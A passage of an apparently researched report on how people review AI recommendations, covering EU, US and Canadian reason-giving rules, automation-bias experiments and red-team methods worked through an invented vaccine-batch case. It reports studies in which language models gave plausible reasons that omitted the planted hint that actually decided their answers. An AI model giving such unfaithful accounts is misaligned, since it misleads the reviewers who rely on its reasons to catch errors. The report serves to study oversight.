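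Proving a breach would be difficult too. A single wrong approval can't establish automation bias, because the overseer may have weighed the evidence carefully and still been wrong. In many cases nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. An authority would need to examine a series of decisions, preferably on cases with known answers. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards now being written for the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias, and want both providers and deployers held accountable. This would probably help more with preventing bias than with proving it, since research can identify misleading interfaces but can't establish whether a particular official was misled.

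None of this has been properly tested in practice yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

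### Medical software that a doctor can check

American medical law doesn't require reasons, but a developer that supplies them can avoid having its software regulated as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. If it fails any of the four, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

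The FDA published its current reading of the criteria in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To meet the fourth, it recommends that developers give the professional:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is meant for;
- the inputs it needs, with instructions on how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the groups of patients on whom it performs unevenly or remains untested;
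- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any input that is missing or corrupted.

One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It identifies the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and warns if the medical record lacks expected information. A doctor who knows the guidelines can check the match regardless of how the software produced its list. The FDA applies the same standard to proprietary software and warns against giving the doctor too much information.

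These are FDA recommendations, and a developer may meet the fourth criterion in another way. The developer may need to run usability tests "in some cases", but the FDA sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that doctors must catch. The criterion also doesn't require doctors to pass the software's reasons on to patients. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device.

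The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also notes that automation bias grows when people must act urgently. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore escape regulation, while a sepsis alarm or a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device.

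In its 2022 guidance, the FDA placed the limit on time-critical software under the third criterion, which concerns support for a professional's judgement. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA has now moved the limit to the fourth, without changing its overall approach or defining "time critical". The move makes sense, since lack of time is a reason to doubt that anyone will check. It isn't quite complete, because in several examples the FDA still says that urgent software fails the third criterion or the fourth.

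The other change, which matters more for review, concerns software that gives one specific answer rather than a list of options. In 2022, the FDA treated such software as a device. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Its examples include a program that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the doctor should also check whether the alternatives really are improbable, and the program has excluded them before the doctor sees its output.

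If a doctor can check the software's reasoning, the FDA doesn't require its own evaluation first, so the doctor's review in effect replaces the regulator's. This is reasonable if doctors usually do check. If they suffer from automation bias even with plenty of time, as the research in Green's paper suggests they would, some software will reach patients without effective review by anyone.

### Canada's sliding scale

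Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets stricter requirements for decisions with more serious effects. It covers federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them, for example about benefits or visas. Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. These range from level I, for decisions with brief and reversible effects, to level IV, for decisions with irreversible and perpetual effects.

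A level I system needs no peer review. At levels II and III, the department must have at least one qualified expert review the system, and at level IV at least two. The experts may be academics, specialists in another public body or contractors. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before using the system. The reviewers examine the system in general, much as in the advance justification Green proposes.

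The required explanation also depends on the system's level. For common results of a level I system, the department can post a general explanation on a website. At higher levels, the department must explain a refusal to the person affected, including the software's role and the main factors behind the decision. Software may make the final decision at levels I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV.

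Much therefore depends on the questionnaire, which the department fills in about its own project. A department in a hurry has an incentive to describe the effects as reversible. The directive is also government policy rather than a statute, so a breach leads first to corrective measures within government. A person who wants the decision overturned generally has to go through ordinary appeal or judicial review.

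### How courts review an agency's reasons afterwards

American courts can go further than any of these regimes in judging whether the reasons are good. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required a safety agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. The agency had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it had come to doubt that the belts would work. The Court found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

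A judge reviewing an agency's decision examines the agency's reasoning, not whether it chose the best policy. An agency can lose because it ignored an important alternative or contradicted its own evidence, then make the same decision again with better reasons. It must defend the decision with the reasons it had at the time and can't rely on reasons its lawyers thought of later, even good ones.

A dispute over humanities grants shows what this involves when officials use a chatbot. In April 2025 the federal government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) found that two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, made the decisive choices. Neither had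 experience managing grants.

NEH staff had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For grants with no such rating, one of the DOGE employees gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. He asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither employee read the grant applications.

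ChatGPT produced explanations as requested. It classified a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes as DEI, but its explanation only summarised the project. It also classified a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a project with veterans in West Texas, explaining that the West Texas project focused on veterans.

There was also a human in the loop, NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. He received the lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations. He objected that some of the grants showed no connection to DEI and that cancelling them was unjustified. The two DOGE employees rejected his recommendation, and the cancellation letters went out with his signature, which DOGE staff had typed.

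The government first gave the court a record of 27 documents, which contained very little of this. None of them explained how the grants were selected or mentioned generative AI. McMahon ruled that she could not review the decision without the material that had informed it. After she ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, and the use of ChatGPT became known.

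In May 2026 McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and ordered the government to rescind them. She found that the government had violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to choose the grants. She left the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it and the plaintiffs didn't need it to win. The case therefore doesn't establish whether a chatbot's one-line explanation can satisfy *State Farm*. It would be surprising if it could when nobody had defined the criterion or read the applications.

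McMahon ruled that the government can't treat ChatGPT as an independent actor, at least in her court. Once officials adopt its classifications in their decisions, she held, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reported that it was not immediately clear whether the government would appeal.

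### Whether the law tests the reasons or only their presence

A legal duty to give reasons can require an organisation to give some reason, to give its real reason, or to have a good reason. Each requirement is more demanding than the last, and most of these regimes concentrate on the first two.

| Regime | Must the stated reasons be the real ones? | Does anyone test whether they are good? |
|---|---|---|
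| US credit law | Yes | No, apart from the ban on discrimination |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes, the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied | Not as part of the right to an explanation, though the person may be able to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer must give the decision's main elements | Not under Article 86 |
| FDA's fourth criterion | The software should show how it applied its logic to the patient | The doctor can, but nobody has to confirm that they did |
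| Canadian directive | The department must give the principal factors | Experts review the system before launch, from level II upwards |
| US review of agency action | Yes, a court can reject a contrived reason | Yes, if someone sues, though the judge defers to the agency on policy |

There is a case for requiring only that institutions give their real reasons, without also requiring that the reasons be good. Legislators can't write down what makes a good reason to refuse a loan, and a lender that has to disclose a foolish one may be embarrassed into dropping it. Some institutions need more than this. For example, bank supervisors' guidance calls for experts to challenge the models themselves. Experiments can test whether the reasons also help people decide more accurately, but none of these laws makes the duty to give reasons depend on the results.

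Even a requirement to give real reasons is hard to enforce without a record to check them against. The humanities grant holders obtained their record through a lawsuit and a court order. A borrower whose letter gives "length of residence" as a reason cannot easily find out whether the model used it.

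## Do an AI system's stated reasons help reviewers catch its errors?

An AI system's stated reasons help reviewers catch its errors mainly when checking the reasons takes much less work than doing the task from scratch. When checking is laborious, an explanation tends to make people accept more of the system's advice, right or wrong. Researchers have tested this on online workers and law students, and have also tested how doctors respond to wrong AI advice. They have also found that the reasons a model states are often not the ones that produced its answer.

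### Why explanations can raise agreement without raising accuracy

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the system in these studies was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores, including an explanation they hadn't understood.

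Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the system performed about equally well. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer.

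On the beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence score. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, which is not significantly different from 89%. Explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

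The logic questions are the closest to a modern reviewer's situation, because workers who received a wrong recommendation also read a competent argument for it, of the kind language models now produce on demand. No software could write a decent argument at the time, so one of the researchers prepared the arguments from a test-preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researcher made up equally concise arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone.

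The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about them, workers who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on these reviews unaided. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing a few clear mistakes, the workers learned to rely on the system less.

### Making people think before they see the answer

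If people don't engage with explanations, an institution might force them to. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three ways of doing this with 199 online workers. The task was to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. Some workers had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

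When the system picked the wrong ingredient, workers who saw its suggestion and explanation right away followed the suggestion 64% of the time. Across the three designs that forced workers to think, they followed it 48% of the time. These designs raised correct choices on these meals from 8% to 27%, but workers with no AI help got 49% right, so the designs recovered a bit less than half of the lost accuracy.

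The headline result gives only limited support for making reviewers commit to a view first, though it is often cited as evidence for doing so. It pools the three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so deciding first may work no better than waiting half a minute. Forcing also didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, including those where the system was right. Workers found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without.

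The workers also tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An institution that chose its review software by asking staff which version they liked would probably pick one that was less effective at reducing over-reliance.

### Making the check cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that forcing designs also make people reject more good advice. They propose a different explanation for over-reliance: people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither.

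They tested this with mazes much like those in Fok and Weld's argument. A simulated AI system named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. In small and medium mazes, the path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where the path saved the most work, people who saw it accepted wrong exits less often.

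Further experiments supported the same account. The path helped more when it was easier to follow, and written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to use than a highlighted line. People also relied less on wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for correct ones. The pattern seems similar in medicine, where *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to corroborate.

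In the mazes, the system's path went through a wall whenever it was wrong, so anyone who followed the path would find the error. A bad argument for refusing a loan may have no flaw that is as easy to see. The experiments show that people will check when checking takes little effort and errors are obvious, but in most institutions the main difficulty is making errors obvious.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

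Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the system. They did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone.

When people alone outperformed the system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the system outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the system alone.

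Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the system's advice. Explanations from the system made no significant difference.

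These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. They included 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

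Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without one. Explanations may have contributed to those gains, but the result doesn't show that they helped anyone catch an error, because a person who blindly follows a more accurate system will also do better than a person working alone. The finding is also exploratory, and the two groups of experiments may have differed in ways that matter more than the explanations.

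Both analyses raise a problem for institutional review. If a system is more accurate on average than its reviewers, giving them the final decision will tend to reduce accuracy unless the procedure helps them identify the system's mistakes.

### The Los Angeles court trial

The tool for checking default judgments in Los Angeles is an attempt to do that with real documents. Before testing it, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the creditor should have received less, and in 32% the court should have required amended paperwork first.

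The researchers recruited 66 law students for the trial and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's attorneys. They assigned the students at random to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and decided whether the filings met seven legal requirements. Students with the tool saw its recommendations and the linked quotations. The researchers scored the answers against the majority view of three trained research assistants who had studied the same files.

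Students with the tool were right about 94% of the time on the average requirement, compared with about 88% for those without it (an exact gain of 5.3 percentage points). They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The tool helped most where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. For example, errors about the balance the original lender had written off fell by 62%. Accuracy barely changed on whether the creditor was asking for more than it had originally claimed, which students could check by looking in a known place.

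This fits the maze result well. It is harder to tell how much the tool helped students catch defective cases, because there were so few. Each group completed 204 reviews, and the table shows how many defective cases each group caught.

| What the defect should have led to | Reviews with such a defect | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
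| A smaller judgment | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Amended paperwork | 44 | 38 | 39 |

The middle row is encouraging, but the difference in each of the other two is a single review. Much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms. When no amendments were needed, students still demanded them in 31% of reviews without the tool and 18% with it.

Court staff, unlike the cautious students in the trial, seem to raise too few objections. Among 92 sampled requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds that the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. A tool that reduces false alarms would help these staff less, since they raise hardly any. It might help them catch more defects, but the trial can't show whether it would.

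The students caught most of the tool's mistakes. On several requirements, they also accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool had judged correctly. The losses were smaller than the gains from following correct recommendations.

On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, even though students without it were less accurate than the tool on all seven. That would be an exception to the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, but the margins were not statistically significant.

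Court staff who do real reviews have far more experience with these cases than the students in the trial had, but they spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a shorter time limit might make the tool look better, because people without it couldn't finish. A shorter limit would also leave less time to open the cited pages, which is how a reviewer catches the tool's errors. The students worked in a single four-hour session, whereas staff who use the tool every day may stop checking after months of mostly good advice. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should help show whether this happens.

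The trial also had no group that saw the recommendations without the quotations, so it shows that the tool as a whole helped, but not whether the quotations contributed. Students might have done nearly as well if they had seen only "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

### Evidence without a verdict

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%.

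The 2024 meta-analysis suggests that the workers would make the results worse, so the researchers looked for sentences where people had the advantage. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the same answer. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the workers judged those sentences and the fact-checker judged the rest.

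They then gave different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output. The figures below are for individual workers on those 280 difficult sentences.

| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

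Workers who saw reasoning and a verdict gained the most accuracy when the fact-checker was right and lost the most when it was wrong. Evidence alone was the only form of help that raised accuracy when the fact-checker was right without lowering it when it was wrong, and the only one that significantly improved accuracy overall. When Jain and colleagues used majority votes from workers who saw only the evidence for the difficult sentences, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%.

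That last figure probably makes the result look slightly better than it was. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, and some workers had practised in earlier rounds.

The results changed considerably with practice. In a later round, workers without help were right 82.7% of the time over the whole set, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped workers on the difficult sentences, and seeing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate than having no help. An institution that tests its review process only once, with new staff, may be relying on a result that no longer holds once those staff gain experience.

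The Los Angeles court has reason to show its tool's verdicts, because the tool was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, and a verdict from a system that is usually right is useful information. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, tested their forms of help on sentences chosen because the fact-checker was weak there. A reasonable compromise would be to show the evidence without a verdict when the system's confidence is low, provided its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. This was true of the fact-checker, but an institution would have to test it for its own system.

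### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

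These radiologists had the image and the training to read it, but to check a suggestion they had to do the whole task again. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect people to defer to the AI in that situation. The experiment probably overstates the problem in hospitals, since users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 12 of every 40 mammograms.

Other medical studies found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered participants' accuracy below what they achieved without AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

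It is less clear what a model's reasons add to this effect in medicine. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most research on doctors and language models has measured diagnostic accuracy and neglected how the models' explanations influence doctors. A fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis might make matters worse, as it did with the law school questions. But it might also mention a symptom the patient doesn't have, which a doctor could notice immediately.

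### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A reviewer can judge an argument without knowing whether it produced the model's answer, but some uses of reasons depend on whether it did. The hint experiments described earlier matter for those uses. Researchers ask the same question with and without the hint and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. Only the hint has changed, so it probably caused most of the switches, although a few may be random. The researchers then count how often the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

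Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version with a subtler hint. They began the prompt with several worked examples, arranged so that the correct answer was always option A. Models became more likely to choose A on the next question, and gave plausible reasons for it that did not mention the pattern.

Reasoning models also usually failed to acknowledge the hint. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), mentioned earlier, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. In individual settings the rate was often below 20%.

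These rates come from experiments with planted hints, so they don't measure how often a bank's or hospital's AI explanations are false. A model's explanation may be more likely to mention ordinary evidence than a tip the model wasn't supposed to use. But the experiments show that an argument that looks complete and sensible can leave out what decided the answer.

An AI system's stated reasons may differ from the real cause of its recommendation, and how much this matters depends on what the reviewer uses the reasons for. Suppose the court tool marks a requirement as satisfied mainly because the creditor is a familiar company, but cites a genuine bill of sale that proves the creditor owns the debt. The real cause is a bad one, but the requirement is met, so the reviewer should accept the recommendation.

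A reviewer who has read 50 sound explanations from the tool may conclude that it reasons carefully from documents. But if its approvals actually depend on familiarity with the company, it will also approve that company's defective filings, and the reviewer could not have learned this from the 50 explanations. Refuting a stated reason also has limited value if the answer doesn't depend on it. A reviewer who shows that the bill of sale is invalid and runs the tool again may get the same answer with a different document cited.

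Unfaithful reasons do the most harm when the reviewer has little other evidence, as with a forecast that an applicant won't repay a loan. A loan officer may approve the refusal because "unstable income" sounds like a fair reason, when the model based its forecast on the applicant's postcode. An American lender that copied that stated reason into its refusal letter could unknowingly breach its duty to give the real reasons.

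### What the evidence leaves out

A model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, so reviewers can ignore the account and check the evidence the model cites. This approach is mostly right, and it worked at Google DeepMind. But whatever produced the answer may also have influenced which evidence the model selected. A model that took its answer from a hint can still find true statements that support it.

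In an invented example, a creditor sues over a debt in 2024. The AI tool marks the deadline for suing as met, and accurately quotes the creditor's complaint and a sworn declaration, which both put the last payment in December 2022. If that date were right, the suit would be well within the four-year limit. But a bank statement on page 41 of the file shows that the last payment was in 2019, so the creditor has sued too late. A reviewer who carefully reads only the two cited documents will approve the case. Without the tool, the same reviewer might have leafed through the file and found the statement.

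In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, when the system highlighted only the words that supported its recommendation, workers could stop reading after a positive opening sentence and miss a strongly negative ending. Highlighting the strongest words for and against the recommendation seemed to reduce over-reliance. In the main study, however, it didn't make people significantly more accurate overall than highlighting only the supporting words.

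The results at Google DeepMind are more reassuring. When the fact-checker reached the wrong verdict, the evidence it selected didn't make workers less accurate on average. But those workers had read warnings that the evidence could be insufficient or misleading, and they could search the web. A reviewer who sees only what the system provides has no such protection. There was also no particular reason for the fact-checker's selection of evidence to be misleading, whereas training that rewards a system for winning approval could make its selection more one-sided.

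Selective evidence is a bigger problem when a system claims that something is absent from a file than when it claims that something is present. A system can show that a file contains a signed declaration by producing it, but to show that no document contradicts the date of the last payment, it would have to account for every page, which no quotation can do. The court tool retrieves only a few pages for each question. Its makers found that it rarely missed relevant pages in the cases they used to develop it. That is somewhat reassuring, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the tool missed a page in the case under review.

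An institution can require a separate search for evidence against the recommendation and give reviewers the whole file in searchable form. It could also have a second AI system argue against the recommendation, although opposing arguments from the fact-checker neither misled nor helped the workers who saw them.

None of these measures would show how often the selected evidence misleads the institution's reviewers. To find out, someone has to read the complete files for a random sample of cases, without seeing the recommendation, and compare the results. The research assistants in Los Angeles needed about 14 minutes to review a case in full. Doing this for one case in 20 would add an average of about 42 seconds to the four minutes that court staff now spend on each case.

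## How does a team of experts attack a recommendation, and does this improve decisions?

Experts attack a recommendation by testing its assumptions, building the case for a rival conclusion, and imagining how the decision could fail. Several experiments with human groups suggest that these methods lead to better plans than accepting a proposal or aiming for consensus. But people respond less well to an objection when they know the objector is playing a role. And when researchers tested one of the intelligence agencies' best-known methods, it did not make analysts more accurate.

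### A second recommendation about batch 417

At the invented ministry, doctors use the ten-day suspension of batch 417 to re-examine the patients. They trace two of the 14 fevers to other illnesses, leaving 12 cases. The ministry then asks its AI system what went wrong with the batch. The system compares two explanations, contamination at the factory and faulty storage afterwards. It favours contamination by 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and recommends destroying every remaining dose.

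A contaminated batch is dangerous wherever nurses use it, but a storage fault affects only the doses that got too warm. If those doses spoiled in one clinic's refrigerator, destroying the whole batch would needlessly leave most of the region without a vaccine. The red team has two days to work with the system's file and the ministry's records.

### Six ways to attack a recommendation

A key assumptions check is usually a good start. The team writes the conclusion in one sentence and lists everything that must be true for it to follow, including things the file doesn't mention. For each assumption, the team asks how anyone knows it is true and what would happen to the conclusion if it were false. The team then investigates the assumptions that are both doubtful and important. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* collects such techniques for analysts who work with incomplete and ambiguous information.

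The argument for contamination rests on the unchecked assumption that the fevers are spread across the region in roughly the same proportions as the doses. A red team member sorts the cases by clinic and finds that 10 of the 12 come from just one.

In devil's advocacy, one person makes the strongest case against the recommendation, whatever they believe. They present its weakest points to the decision-maker and hear the reply. The Catholic Church created such a post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and Israeli military intelligence has a permanent unit that does this. At the ministry, the devil's advocate only has to show that destroying the batch would be a mistake, and doesn't have to explain the fevers.

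A rival team uses the same evidence to defend a different conclusion, such as "a refrigerator failed at the clinic". Management researchers call a similar procedure dialectical inquiry. One side presents a plan, the other presents a counterplan built on opposing assumptions, and the group debates which assumptions to keep. The decision-maker can then compare two developed cases. This is fairer than devil's advocacy, because almost any conclusion looks weak when only one side has a conclusion to defend.

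The commission that reviewed the intelligence failures over Iraq wanted more of this rivalry, which it called competitive analysis. In *Analysis*, it praised the separation of the agencies' analytic units for encouraging different viewpoints. It warned that a manager with a strong view could reduce the competition. It said such a manager could offer that view as an alternative but should not silence other specialists.

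Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) compares several hypotheses at once. Analysts put the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. They remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses and add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, they check whether misreading a few critical items would change the result, and list future events that would confirm or undermine the conclusion.

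The ministry's table might look like this, with an unrelated infection added as a third explanation.

| Evidence (invented) | Contamination | Faulty storage | Unrelated infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients received batch 417, which made up 80% of doses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The van carrying the batch broke down | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Every patient fell ill within a day of vaccination | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ten of the 12 patients attended one clinic | −1 | 1 | 1 |
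| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Faulty storage ranks first, and the other two explanations tie. The top row doesn't affect the ranking because it fits all three equally well. The third row would be no evidence against an infection if the system searched only for people who fell ill within a day of vaccination, because every case would then meet that description whatever the cause.

The scoring rule is odd because it ignores all the evidence in a hypothesis's favour. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, which loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The rule also ignores how likely each hypothesis was at the start, so the ministry's table leaves out the system's odds of 9 to 1.

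A premortem attacks the decision more than the diagnosis. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the usual steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

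The ministry's team would imagine that six months have passed and destroying the batch was a disaster. Perhaps the fevers continued because the clinic's refrigerator still runs warm, or the disease spread before new doses arrived. Parents who heard the word "contaminated" may have stopped vaccinating their children. The last two failures could happen even if the system is right about contamination.

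Independent re-derivation means that an expert works out the answer from the raw records without seeing the AI's. The expert writes down a conclusion and a probability, and only then opens the system's file. The question put to the expert shouldn't reveal the AI's answer, so "What explains these 12 fevers?" is better than "Was batch 417 contaminated?" Unlike a rival team, the expert is free to agree with the system. But their agreement is weak evidence if the same error, such as a faulty delivery record, misled both the expert and the system, as can also happen when two officers confirm a face match.

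### Checks that use the AI system itself

A red team can also test an AI system in ways few human analysts would tolerate, such as asking it the same question 40 times. Four checks take little enough effort to use on most important recommendations.

- Trace each source. The team opens every record the system cites, confirms that it supports the claim, and follows it back to whoever made the original observation. Two documents that repeat one nurse's report are one piece of evidence.
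- Rephrase the question. The team asks it in several neutral wordings, reverses the order of the explanations, and starts a fresh session each time. If the odds move between 9 to 1 and 2 to 1, nobody should put much weight on the 9. If they barely move, the system is consistent, but it may be consistently wrong.
- Remove or alter one fact. This is the test described earlier for the van's breakdown, and the team should run it several times for each fact. If the answer changes a lot, the team should check that fact with particular care.
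- Ask for the best case against. In a fresh session, the team asks for the strongest argument that faulty storage caused the fevers, and for the records that would confirm it. The team should treat the answer as a list of leads to check.

The third check also shows whether the team can treat the clinic pattern as new evidence. The system may have already used the pattern when it arrived at 9 to 1, so the team removes the clinics' names and runs the system again. If the odds stay about the same, the system probably made little use of the pattern. If they rise well above 9 to 1, the system had already treated the pattern as evidence against contamination, and adjusting the odds again would count it twice.

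### How one finding changes the odds

Suppose the odds stay at 9 to 1 without the clinics' names. The red team then estimates how likely it would be, under each explanation, for 10 of the 12 cases to occur at one clinic. A contaminated batch should cause fevers at every clinic that uses it, so the team puts the probability at 0.02. Faulty storage could mean a broken refrigerator, which would easily produce this pattern, or a fault in the van, which might have affected several clinics, so the team puts the probability at 0.6.

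Bayes' rule gives the new odds. Multiply the old odds by the probability of the evidence under contamination, and divide by its probability under faulty storage:

9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.6 = 0.3

This one fact lowers the odds of contamination to 0.3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%. The system had given contamination a high probability, but it is now the less likely explanation.

However, the result depends heavily on the two estimates, which are the team's own judgements. The table gives the probability of contamination for other values.

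| Probability of the pattern if the batch was contaminated | 0.3 under faulty storage | 0.6 under faulty storage | 0.9 under faulty storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 38% | 23% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| 0.20 | 86% | 75% | 67% |

Only the ratio between the two estimates matters. The system started at 9 to 1 against faulty storage, so storage becomes the more likely explanation only if the pattern is more than nine times as likely under faulty storage as under the alternative. The team's estimates make it 30 times as likely.

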